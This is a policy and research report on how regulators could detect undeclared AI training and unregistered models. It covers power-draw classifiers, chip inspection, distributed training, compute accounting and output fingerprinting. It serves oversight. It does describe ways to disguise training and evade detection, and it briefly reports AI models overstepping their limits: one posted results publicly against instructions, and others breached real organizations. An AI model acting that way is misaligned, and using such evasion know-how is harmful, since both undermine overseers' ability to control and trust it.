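Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip and used the data to build software that recognizes AI training. The software was right 98.2% of the time, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, a cloud company with 1,000 jobs that involved no training would have to look into about 30 of them.

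They then tested the software on 20 families of disguise, each time on one it had not seen before. It still recognized at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families, but accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also depends on readings that nobody has falsified. A customer who rents chips can't easily falsify the readings from the cloud company's own system, but an owner who controls the machines might be able to, unless the chips are protected against tampering.

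Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, again leaving the disguise under test out of the examples given to the software. The software detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the fourth result to at least 98%.

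The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days. The method's drawback is that somebody has to attach the sensors to the chips and keep the owner from interfering with them.

A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and searched its readings for the rhythm of training, allowing for drift. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate. Each test used five minutes of readings, so a site tested around the clock would produce about three false alarms a day if officials treated every result separately.

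Only one of the eight disguises in the simulation worked well, and a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to get an equally good model by a factor of roughly two to four. These results are promising, but they come from a mathematical model of a data center, and other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the detector.

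Officials could also record what a chip's declared work looks like and watch for anything different, without having to anticipate every way of disguising other work. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 and a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

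One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if the rate held for every chip at a site with 32,000 of them, the site would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for many chips departing from their declared work at the same time. They would also need control of the machines while making the original recording. If the owner secretly trains a model during that time, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

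All of these tests identify the type of work, but the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing that could be consistent with a set of power readings. A regulator would want to measure both the type and the amount of computing, because a small experiment and a frontier run can both be training.

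### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which combines training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can account for much of the computing.

Suppose generating attempts accounts for 80% of a reinforcement learning run. A sensor would correctly report inference most of the time, and officials who counted only the remaining 20% would underestimate the run fivefold. The weight updates could still reveal the training if they happen on the same chips, since Kimpson's monitor detected training episodes as short as five seconds. But Kimpson tested training mixed with ordinary inference, not reinforcement learning. If the developer generates the attempts at one site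 and updates the weights at another, the first site may run only inference.

California's rule counts reinforcement learning toward the threshold. A regulator applying a rule like this would need to know what the outputs were used for, because the same chips could be generating answers for customers or training material for the next version of the model. Power readings can't distinguish these uses, so officials would have to ask for records showing where the outputs went, and then check them.

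### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such records against evidence from the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, along with a short digital fingerprint of them. The timing has to be random, or the owner could put harmless weights in memory just before each copy.
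2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
3. For every fingerprint, the developer must identify the training run that produced those weights. It supplies a record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors repeat selected parts of the run on computers that both sides trust and check that the results approximately match. They can do this without seeing the developer's raw data.

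An undeclared run would leave fingerprints that the developer couldn't match to a declared run. Inspectors should be able to detect a false explanation by repeating the calculations, because different training is extremely unlikely to produce the same weights.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share *s* of the chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of those chips is

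1 − (1 − s)^n.

If the developer misused 1% of its chips, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The total number of chips hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that haven't saved a copy recently. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, about 5% of those in a month-long run would have no copy, and the sample would have to grow to about 314.

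A frontier run uses a large share of most owners' chips, so inspectors need to check only a few. Shavit calculated that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month, if the owner had 100,000 chips. Searching the world's stock is harder, because a run on 32,000 chips would use only 0.16% of the stock at the end of 2025. Inspectors would need to check about 1,900 chips for a 95% chance of finding one used in the run, or about 18,700 if the stock grew tenfold.

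The formula covers only chips that the inspector knows about. If a developer trains its model entirely on chips missing from the directory, *s* is zero for the listed chips, and inspectors have no chance of detecting the training however many listed chips they examine. Shavit's scheme therefore includes tracking chips from the factory onward.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems still to be solved. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. No proven method could detect a carefully forged training record. One safeguard would have developers commit to their training data in advance, but this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other work on the same chips, so some chips would have had to be exempt.

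The 2026 classification studies have made real progress on the last of these problems, but forged records remain a problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tests for them among the open challenges, along with tamper-proof enclosures and the small trusted computing clusters on which inspectors would repeat the work. Some chips now have built-in security features that could support the scheme, but these aren't yet secure enough to rely on.

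Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler physical restriction. Inspectors could limit how much data enters and leaves a group of, say, 128 chips, while letting the chips within the group communicate quickly. The group could then send text to users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the developer's code. The restriction suits a data center that claims to do only inference, though it would do little to stop a site from producing text for reinforcement learning.

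### Training across many sites

Limiting connections is useful because a developer can spread its chips across several buildings. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, and compression reduces the amount of data they need to send.

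Some developers would openly split a training run across data centers to get around limits on local power supplies. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a 2025 assessment by Epoch AI's Sevilla and Troynikov, who considered it feasible to link 23 large data centers drawing a combined 10 gigawatts. Satellites and power companies could detect every one of these sites, so officials would mainly have to make sure they counted the work as a single run.

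Training runs over slower connections have been smaller. Rahman checked his simulations against Covenant-72B, a distributed run published in 2026. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow links caused little delay. At a common ratio of 20 tokens of training data per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is a sixteenth of the EU's threshold and roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, released in 2025. Developers often use more data than this, so the actual gap could be smaller.

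Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed both the EU's and New York's thresholds using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. But the computing would be much less productive, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and each site has limited memory. In the simulation, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP produced a model only about as good as one from an efficient single-site run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore break the law this way and still be well behind the frontier.

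This makes it hard to choose a minimum size for the sites that must register. The strictest proposal Rahman considers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 1.4 kW per chip, 16 H100s draw about 22 kW, far too little for a satellite or power company to detect. But this limit would also cover many universities and small businesses, and Rahman's results suggest that a determined developer could still stay under it.

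A developer using small sites would need many of them, which raises the risk of discovery. Dividing 32,000 chips into groups of 16 would take 2,000 sites, even before counting the loss of efficiency. If each site independently had a 0.1% chance of discovery, officials would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. Rahman warns, though, that they might not be able to prove that the site was part of a larger run.

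He recommends a registration limit for the total memory of a group of chips as well as its computing speed, since a site needs enough memory to hold its part of the model. He also recommends tracking chip sales, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. These methods could reveal links between thousands of small sites that may look unrelated from the outside, because somebody has to buy the chips, pay the bills and coordinate the work.

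## Unregistered models inside registered companies

A large developer can keep a model secret without hidden chips or scattered small sites by training it in a declared data center, on lawfully bought chips, alongside many other jobs. Power meters, satellite images and chip records would show heavy computing, which officials expect at such a company, but not that one of the jobs had produced a model nobody outside knows about, or that a known model had become much more capable.

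### Models in use before the public could see them

Several examples came to light in 2026. None of these models was an unregistered system, because no US registration rule was in force yet.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by what it called an "internal frontier model", quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later over a sign error, and that computers could check formal proofs for only about 42% of the main results. Mathematicians still have to judge much of the work, but the release is good evidence that OpenAI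 had a very capable model that the public couldn't use.

Such abilities can appear quickly. In September, OpenAI said an internal model had solved more than 100 open math problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That is less than a third of the usual interval between the risk summaries California requires.

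OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The public had known about the model since May, when OpenAI announced that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The paper revealed that staff using the model under monitoring had seen behavior the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model posted results on a public website despite being told to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused internal use, added safeguards and restored limited access several weeks before it published the paper, so outsiders learned about the pause only after it was over.

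Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. One of the models was internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). According to Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. Narayan adds that laboratories often run models internally that are more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

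In each case, most of what the public knows comes from the developer, and officials can be just as dependent on developers for information. OpenAI's chief executive demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before its release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, but that was the company's choice. These examples therefore can't show how many other internal models exist.

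### What the law requires before release

The main duties in California and New York begin at different points in a model's life.

| What triggers the duty | What the developer must provide | What officials learn about an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A public report on the model | Nothing until the developer releases it |
| Training | In New York, a registration statement | The company and its owners, but no list of models |
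| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Whatever the company's summary includes |
| A critical safety incident | A report, including whether internal use was involved | That a model was involved in a serious incident |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore give a model to outside testers and its entire staff without having to publish a report. New York uses the same definition.

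The EU's notification deadline depends on training compute, but it is less clear whether the deadline applies to a model the developer never puts on the market. Some of the federal bills would require tests or risk assessments before internal use, but none is law.

The duty to send risk summaries comes closest to covering internal models. It applies to large frontier developers, the same group that must register in New York. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state must agree to the change. Both states keep the summaries out of public records. An earlier version of the California bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

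Neither statute requires the summary of risk to name each model, give its training compute or describe its abilities. If a company used five frontier models internally and assessed them together, its summary could truthfully describe the safeguards and conclude that the risk is low without saying how many models there are. If the company then trained a sixth, officials would have no earlier count to compare with.

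The duty also covers only "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarize. Large developers can't avoid assessments entirely, because each must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages these risks. But each company writes its own framework, and although the framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, neither statute defines that word. A company might decide that use by 20 researchers doesn't qualify.

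Leaving out a dangerous model could still break the law. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the state would have to find out about the model before it could bring a case.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report co-written by Ziosi, explains that California's law leaves companies to design safeguards and disclose evidence because they know the technology best, while government bodies check their claims. The report adds that California needs more capacity for evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise favors starting with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good reasons not to prescribe every safeguard, but they aren't reasons to avoid asking for a list of models. Such a list would be short and require no agreement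 on how to measure risk.

New York might be able to get a list of companies' frontier models without a new statute, since the New York State Senate text lets the state add questions to the registration form. The form could ask for each frontier model a company has trained or started training, including internal ones, with a code name, a start date and an estimate of compute. A new model would then probably count as a material change, and the company would have to update its registration. The state would have to keep these entries confidential, because a list of unreleased models would interest thieves and competitors.

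### Employees who know about the model

Employees are the most likely to know about an internal model. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek a court order and recover legal fees.

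The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips may see an unfamiliar training run every day and still not be covered. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the Assembly analysis. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the provisions but credits the law with recognizing that employees at AI companies need a secure way to report concerns and reminders of their rights.

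Older California law protects employees more generally when they report a suspected violation of law, but having an unlisted internal model isn't a violation if no rule requires a list. An employee outside the safety team who reported such a model would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had also omitted a required summary or lied about the risk. A duty to list models would make leaving one out a violation, which would help protect whoever reported it. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there would have to rely on other employment law.

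The chance that someone reports an unregistered model depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project known to 50 people would have about a 40% chance of being reported, and one known to 300 about 95%. But employees influence one another, so the chance may be much lower for a team that believes in its work. Modifying an existing model may also take far fewer people than building a new one.

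### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, asks companies to monitor their frontier models during training as well as after release, so its controls apply to internal models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have an internal team that checks its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

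On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

These auditors might find an undisclosed model, but their main task is to assess whether the company's controls work. An auditor who tests the controls on four models the company presents can write an accurate report and never learn of a fifth. To check whether the company has disclosed all its models, the auditor would need to see the full record of computing jobs and choose which ones to examine.

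Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore apparently choose its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. An auditor who found a hidden model would report it to the board committee, but the accord creates no legal duty to tell a regulator. The accord is voluntary, so a company could also leave it.

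An evaluator who works inside the company all year is more likely than a visiting auditor to find an unregistered model. A model can appear, cause trouble and go back into use between two visits, as OpenAI's pause suggests. An embedded evaluator might hear staff mention an unfamiliar code name or notice researchers using a tool that isn't on the list. The SAFE AI Act draft and Senator Schiff's proposal would both require embedded evaluators.

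A company that decides which meetings evaluators attend and which systems they can open can hide a project from them. A useful mandate would let evaluators search job records, interview any employee privately and contact the regulator without the company's approval. Evaluators may also become reluctant to report colleagues they have worked with for years, which is a reason to rotate the evaluators.

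### Comparing computing records with declared models

Compute accounting, which compares chip time with declared work, could also reveal an undisclosed training run inside a known company. For example, a company with 100,000 chips as fast as an Nvidia H100 has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days.

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence from outside the project team |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 75 million | Customer bills |
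| Training a declared model | 80 million | Saved copies and logs of the run |
| Experiments and tests | 25 million | Records from the system that assigns jobs to chips |
| Idle or under repair | 16 million | Power use and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 20 million | None |

At 40% of full speed, 20 million chip-hours produce about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below New York's. If the same gap appeared in four successive quarters, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a frontier model under New York's definition. The auditor should therefore carry unexplained chip-hours forward each quarter. Failed jobs or poor records could also explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that the company has a hidden model.

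A careful company would avoid leaving a gap by recording the secret run as experiments. This is hard to rule out, because honest developers also use a lot of computing for experiments. On Egan and Heim's figures, a company with a run of 80 million chip-hours could plausibly claim at least another 80 million for experiments, which is more than the 69 million or so needed for a second run at New York's threshold.

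The auditor can ask for details of every job above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of New York's threshold. The 25 million chip-hours of experiments in the table could contain at most 36 jobs of that size, few enough to check. The company could split a run into smaller jobs, so the auditor would also need to trace which jobs started from weights saved by earlier jobs.

This method is better at finding large training runs than new abilities. Fairly brief extra training could make a declared model much more capable without leaving a suspicious gap. Using the finished model may also take very little computing. The results in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If all 4,000 attempts had taken that long and used eight chips each, the total would be 96,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.05% of the time in the table. An evaluator would have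 to test the model to find out what it can do.

State law doesn't guarantee that companies will keep the computing records a regulator would need to compare with a list of models. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. To make the comparison, a regulator would need a rule requiring companies to keep job records and information about saved weights for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

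An auditor also has to trust whoever supplies the records. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide an independent total of the computing used, unless the cloud company is helping to hide the project. If the developer owns its chips, its employees control the job records. Power bills can show that the chips were busy, and tamper-resistant logs on the chips could eventually show more, but today an auditor would depend largely on the developer's staff to explain which model each job was training.

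## Recognizing an unregistered model from its outputs or copies

Once people outside a company can use a model, investigators can try to identify it without relying on the company's staff. They can send prompts to the service and compare its answers with those of registered models. If they can get the weights, they can compare them directly with the weights of registered models. They may conclude that the service runs a registered model, a model derived from one, or a model that matches nothing on record.

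### Comparing answers

Models answer in characteristic ways, even when the answer is one word. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 questions such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet" to 94 models, usually eight times each. The models mostly gave the same common answers, but each also repeated some unusual ones. A model's profile records how many times it gives each answer. An investigator can put the same questions to an unidentified service and calculate which profile makes the service's answers most likely.

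The method estimates the probability that a model would give a particular answer as

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where *n* is how often the model gave that answer when Parikh profiled it, *N* is how often it answered the question, and *V* is roughly the number of different answers on record. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never did, and *V* is 20. The probabilities are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" counts 61 to 1 in favor of the first model. Multiplying the probabilities for all the answers gives each model's score.

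An investigator with only an ordinary customer's access can identify the exact model from forty of its answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Adding a hidden instruction before the user's question lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, though asking more questions recovered much of the loss.

Parikh then checked 96 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests. Between them, they were advertised as serving 13 open-weight models, and 92 matched the model advertised. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4. It usually identified itself as Gemma 4, and its bills matched the way Gemma 4 divides text into tokens. The provider replied that it was serving Llama but did not address the bills. Of the other three mismatches, one was probably the right model with its reasoning mode switched off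 and two remained unresolved, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove substitution.

Checking a model's claimed identity requires reference answers from only one model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested this on 165 models, using requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" in four languages. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. It was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different hosting company, as they often would if a registry collected them from the developer.

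Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the error rates of two existing tests on six endpoints they had built, three of which secretly ran a different model from the one advertised. LLMmap, which compares responses to specially designed questions with a database of known models, wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

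The researchers then tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed the LLMmap check. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled a model with nine billion weights. But their scores in a mathematics competition were 2 to 8 points below GPT-5's, a smaller gap than the researchers would expect from such a small model. LLMmap can match an endpoint only to models in its database, so these two may have been running a model that the database doesn't include.

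### Deciding that a model is unknown

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) explains that this kind of identification method assigns every set of answers to some model on its list, even if the model that produced them isn't listed. Parikh's method has the same limitation. To find undeclared models, investigators must also decide whether the best match is close enough.

*CAPTA* (2026) tested such a decision by leaving five of 25 models off the reference list. The table gives its results at three settings. The last column is a calculation for a hypothetical market of 1,000 services, ten of which run unlisted models, assuming the test wrongly rejects listed models at exactly the target rate.

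| Target rate for wrongly rejecting a listed model | Unlisted models detected | Listed models correctly identified | Share of "unknown" results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% | 45% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 15% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% | 9% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than half of the "unknown" results would come from listed models. An authority could repeat the test with new questions before contacting anyone, but this won't help if the service's settings cause the mismatch.

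### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A fine-tuned model usually still resembles the model it came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this resemblance. The tester sends random short prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, then counts how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches the first token of each other model's answer.

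Suppose the suspect model's outputs match those of its possible parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and those of the closest control model on 30%. The difference is about 4.7 times the standard error, far more than chance would normally produce. If the figures were 31% and 30%, the difference would be about half a standard error, which chance could easily produce.

On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the family links the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. It needs only query access, but it depends on suitable control models. With four controls chosen at random from the more varied collection, over 90% of the reported links were false. The tested models had at most four billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin.

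Heavy modification can hide a model's origin even when no one is trying to hide it. Bruckner found that a model Nvidia had openly derived from Llama 3.3 answered more like the Qwen models, which come from another company. His method placed a model in the correct family only 59.5% of the time.

Tests that use the weights can do better. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) traced all 76 modified models in its test to the correct one of six original families. Every model belonged to one of those families, so the test didn't measure whether the method can recognize a model from outside them. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used statistical patterns in the weights to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The similarity is a reason to ask how Huawei trained the model, but it doesn't prove that the model derives from Qwen.

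Distillation is harder to detect, because the new model learns from another model's outputs and needn't contain any of that model's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls detecting it directly "quite difficult". It is easier if investigators also have an earlier version of the suspect model, since they can examine what changed between the two.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on correct answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. Their test caught every distilled suspect at a setting meant to limit false accusations to 2%. But the study was preliminary. It used only one teacher model, and all the suspects were based on one small model.

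A developer can prepare for distillation by adding a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that a statistical test can detect. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark in one model's weights carried over to a second model trained on the first model's outputs. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning weakens this kind of evidence. A watermark also can't help with outputs that others collected before the developer added it.

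### What the registry would have to hold

The simplest record a registry can keep is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files produce the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from it, so a developer could give the hash to the authority without handing over the model.

However, a hash identifies only an exact copy of a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, and comparing two hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. Fine-tuning a model changes the hash, as does quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Even saving the same weights in another file format can change it.

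| What the registry holds | What it helps to recognize | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of the weights | An exact copy of the file | Somebody has changed the file, or investigators can't get it |
| Approximate fingerprint of the weights | Many modified copies | Investigators can't get the weights |
| Reference answers | A service running the same model | The service uses different settings, or its operator knows the questions |
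| Permission to query the model | A service running the same model, using new questions | The developer has withdrawn the model |

Permission to query the registered model is the most useful of these for checking services. An operator that recognizes published test questions could send them to the registered model and use another model for everything else. Investigators can counter this by writing new questions, but they need the registered model's answers for comparison. They should also collect those answers themselves, because a dishonest developer could submit answers from a different model.

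New York's registry doesn't require any of this, but the state could collect reference answers from publicly available models without developers' cooperation. Parikh's audit cost $7.20 in total.

### What an unknown result means

These tests can give good evidence that a service is running a known model under another name, but they can't show that an unrecognized model should have been registered. It might be a new model well below the compute threshold or a registered one running with unusual settings.

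When a test finds no link between two models, the test may have failed. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method that compares how services count tokens. It worked perfectly on the cases used to develop it. On new cases, it produced a usable measurement only half the time, and when it did, it recognized only half of the related pairs. Investigators should therefore record inconclusive tests separately from evidence that two models differ.

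Tests of what a model knows can suggest how large it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. A model needs weights to store facts that it can't work out by reasoning, so one that knows more obscure facts is probably larger. The study used 93 open-weight models of known size to relate scores to the number of weights. For models left out of that calculation, 72% of the size estimates were within a factor of two of the truth and 86% were within a factor of three.

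Converting size into training compute makes the error much larger. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of data. With 20 tokens per weight, a model with *W* weights needs about

6 × W × 20W = 120W² FLOP.

If investigators estimate that a model has 500 billion weights, this formula gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the estimate could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the model could have anywhere from 167 billion to 1.5 trillion weights. The compute would then be between 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above New York's.

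A different ratio of data to weights would also change the result. The formula could greatly overestimate the compute for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token, because the study found that a model's factual knowledge depends more on its total number of weights, while training compute depends on the number used for each token.

Investigators might do better by comparing the unknown model with a registered one of known size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) studies such comparisons and treats size differences of at least 40% as large enough to matter in practice. Evidence from a comparison like this could justify asking the developer for training records but would be far too weak to support a fine.

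### Stolen, modified and mislabeled models

If a thief posts stolen weights online without changing them, a hash can identify them immediately, provided the developer has filed one. If the thief sells access instead, investigators have to compare the service's answers with the original model's. A match doesn't prove theft, because the service may be a lawful customer passing requests to the developer. Investigators could send the service an unusual message and ask the developer whether it reached the developer's servers. If it didn't, somebody may be running a separate copy, though the developer would also have to check whether the copy belongs to a hosting company it has authorized.

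Sometimes investigators have only text, such as posts by a suspicious social media account. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes testing whether such text is related to the order in which the developer trained the model on its data. The test requires a record of that order, which a developer could keep privately and use when it suspects theft.

Matching a modified open-weight model to its original often helps the operator. If a small company's unfamiliar model is a fine-tuned copy of a known one, the company probably didn't do a large training run of its own, and so apparently has no duty to register in New York. But the test can't measure how much computing the modification used, so officials might still need to see the company's records.

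Most suspected substitutions in the resale market involve a cheaper or different known model sold under a better-known name. That may be fraud, but it isn't evidence of a hidden frontier model. An unregistered developer could also use a registered model's name to avoid attention. Investigators would then only need to show that the service doesn't match the named model.

### What hosts and app stores can check

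A website that offers weights for download has the files, so it can check every upload against a list of hashes and use approximate fingerprints to look for modified copies. Cloud companies normally can't inspect their customers' model files, but they can send prompts to a public service running on their machines, as any other user can.

App stores usually know even less, because an app may send each question to a model on a remote server. A store can identify the company behind the app and ask which model it uses. If the registry gave every model a public number, the store could also require that number and check that it belongs to the stated model. A matching number would be weak evidence, because anyone can copy one from another model's entry, so the store could also test a sample of the app's answers.

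Checking the operator's identity would exclude many of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues found. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid corporate registration, through a Chinese filing for internet businesses. That filing is separate from China's algorithm registry and doesn't show which model a service runs. Some other resellers display "model verification passed" badges on their own pricing pages, but an app store shouldn't accept these as evidence.

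Hosts and app stores would also have to repeat their tests, because a service can switch models after passing. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers who rely on such services run small checks daily or every few thousand requests.

None of these methods works on a model that only its owner's staff can use and whose weights never leave the company. Some of its text may reach the public, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts did, but investigators would have no reference answers from the model to compare that text with.
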